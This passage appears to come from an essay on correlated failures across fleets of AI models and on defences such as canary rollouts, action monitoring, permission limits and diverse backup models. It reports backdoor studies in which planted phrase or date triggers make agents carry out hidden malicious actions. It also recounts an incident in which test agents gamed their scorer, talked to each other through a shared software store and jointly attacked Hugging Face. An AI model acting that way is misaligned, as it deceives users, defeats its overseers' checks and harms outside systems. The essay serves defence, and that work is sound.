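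Training on clean data can remove some planted triggers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a phrase planted early in post-training worked more than 90% of the time until the researchers trained the model on clean examples of preferred answers. A similar step made almost no difference to Hu and colleagues' largest model, where the trigger's success rate went from 92.0% to 91.3%. Whether a trigger survives therefore seems to depend on when and how the attacker plants it.

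The trigger can also be a date, which a vendor can't roll out in stages, as with Azure's leap-day failure. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that carry out a malicious action when they meet their trigger, without mentioning it in their reply to the user. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), that trigger is the computer's date reaching a chosen year. The agents carried out the malicious action on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Standard alignment tests missed it, but three other methods detected it.

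These experiments show that a model can pass its tests and later act when a shared condition occurs. They do not show that any ordinary commercial model has such a defect, and the idea that one could arise by accident, as in the bank example, is still conjecture. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case that combined a hidden implant, a trigger and destructive action by many agents, although researchers had demonstrated the parts separately. Accidental faults with a trigger have occurred in the software around models, such as the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions resumed after an hour.

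Good behaviour in an early stage is also weaker evidence of good behaviour after full release if the model can distinguish that stage from ordinary use and acts differently in it.

### Behaviour that needs many copies

OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs how they came to cooperate. The investigators, including one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

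OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that all the agents installed software from the same internal store, which did not keep users' activity separate. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used a folder name there to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board.

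By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked.

METR believes that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. For example, an agent could not observe the scorer, which ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that sent information about the scorer to the board. This risked spoiling their own results and could help only the other agents. A developer could repeatedly test one isolated agent without ever seeing this behaviour.

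The agents also acted very much alike. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The share taking part was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and then it rose rapidly. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model.

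A small canary gives copies fewer chances to interact. If a failure requires two particular copies to meet, a 1% canary contains 0.01% of the fleet's possible pairs. If it requires three, the canary contains 0.0001% of the possible groups of three. The messaging in July began among a few dozen agents, so a canary might still have revealed it, but those agents came from a population of tens of thousands.

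OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage and led to a security investigation. OpenAI addressed a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating through the store again. They could still create folders in the new store, and the impossible exercises still gave them a reason to seek help.

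METR's counts are approximate, because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and found errors in the agents' work. The attack happened in a test, with some of the usual safeguards off, so it does not show that customers' agents would do the same. But customers' agents also share websites, code repositories and mailboxes where they could leave each other messages.

### Does random variation protect the fleet?

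AI models may fail less uniformly than ordinary software. Every copy of Google's Service Control crashed when it read the same blank fields, but two copies of an AI model can respond differently to the same input because models usually generate text partly at random.

Random variation between copies gives less protection than it seems to. If a trigger reaches a million copies and each has an independent 8% chance of acting on it, they almost certainly won't all fail, but about 80,000 will, give or take 270, because chance has little effect on the total across so many copies.

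Random variation helps more when an operator asks several copies and takes the majority answer. If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if a misleading question makes each copy wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites research in which taking a poll of models amplified the misconceptions they shared.

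Failures that look different can also have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that AI models wrote to solve the same problems. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs, 11 of them from a single model, failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which could distort these figures. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the mistakes of more capable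 models are more alike.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on what researchers count as independent. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions wrong and 45% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so someone who ignores difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 6.25% of questions. The actual figure is 10.25%, even if the models have nothing in common except which questions are hard for them.

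The objection matters less for choosing a backup than for deciding whether models are too alike. In this example, when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 41% of the time, whatever the reason. This rises to 45% if an unusual event produces only hard questions.

All of these studies measure wrong answers or faulty programs, not harmful actions, so they are indirect evidence about fleet-wide failure. The July attack is more direct evidence, though it is a single case. More than 90% of the established agents on the board joined the attack despite random variation.

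### Protection after the last stage

A full release produces evidence 100 times as fast as a 1% canary, so developers should keep monitoring after the rollout ends. A steady ten dangerous answers a day would give them examples to study, while a jump to thousands in an hour would suggest a shared trigger. Jones and colleagues propose applying their forecasts to live traffic as well, to estimate how close a model is to producing a behaviour that has not yet appeared.

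For agents, the monitor has to check actions as well as replies, because the *SilentCall* agents never mentioned what they had done. It should preferably run on a different model, since AI judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Monitoring also takes time to work. In the bank example, the model would give bad advice about 700 times a minute, so a ten-minute response would come after about 7,000 bad answers.

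Permissions limit how much harm each failure can do, and a company can stage them separately from the model. It could first let its agents read files, then propose changes for a person to approve, then edit a few unimportant files on their own. Each new permission or tool is a change to the fleet and needs its own canary and bake time. But an agent might use a permission safely for a year before something triggers a failure, so some limits should stay in place permanently. If 10,000 agents can each delete only ten records before a person must approve more, a failure triggered in all of them can destroy at most 100,000 records. Matsuoka recommends enforcing such limits outside the model and protecting backups from the agents' credentials.

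A list of permissions may not reveal how agents can influence one another. The July agents could post their messages with only permission to install software. Developers can look for these channels of influence by running many agents together in a closed environment before giving them wider access.

Closing these channels can stop a harmful instruction from spreading. In Matsuoka's example with two kinds of agents, an instruction would die out within either kind alone. When the two kinds exchange messages, the number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1.092 per round, more than doubling in ten rounds. Isolating the agents from outside content and limiting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381, and the instruction soon disappears.

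The operator can switch to an older model if it lacks the defect, but it may not, because successive models may learn from much of the same text, including any poisoned documents. The operator could keep the older model in use for 5% of conversations to confirm that it still works and to provide a control group when something unexpected happens. To take over completely, the older model would have to handle 20 times its usual load, so the operator would need spare capacity or time to move machines to it. Matsuoka points out that replacing a model does not remove a harmful instruction that agents have saved in a shared memory.

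Using models from different developers has the same advantage as using two software products, but it helps less with difficulties that both models share. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs still had substantial failures in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that different models can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. If a false report of a bank failure appears in search results, two unrelated models may both repeat it.

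*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. An operator choosing a second model should therefore give both models the same difficult tasks and count how often both fail the same one.
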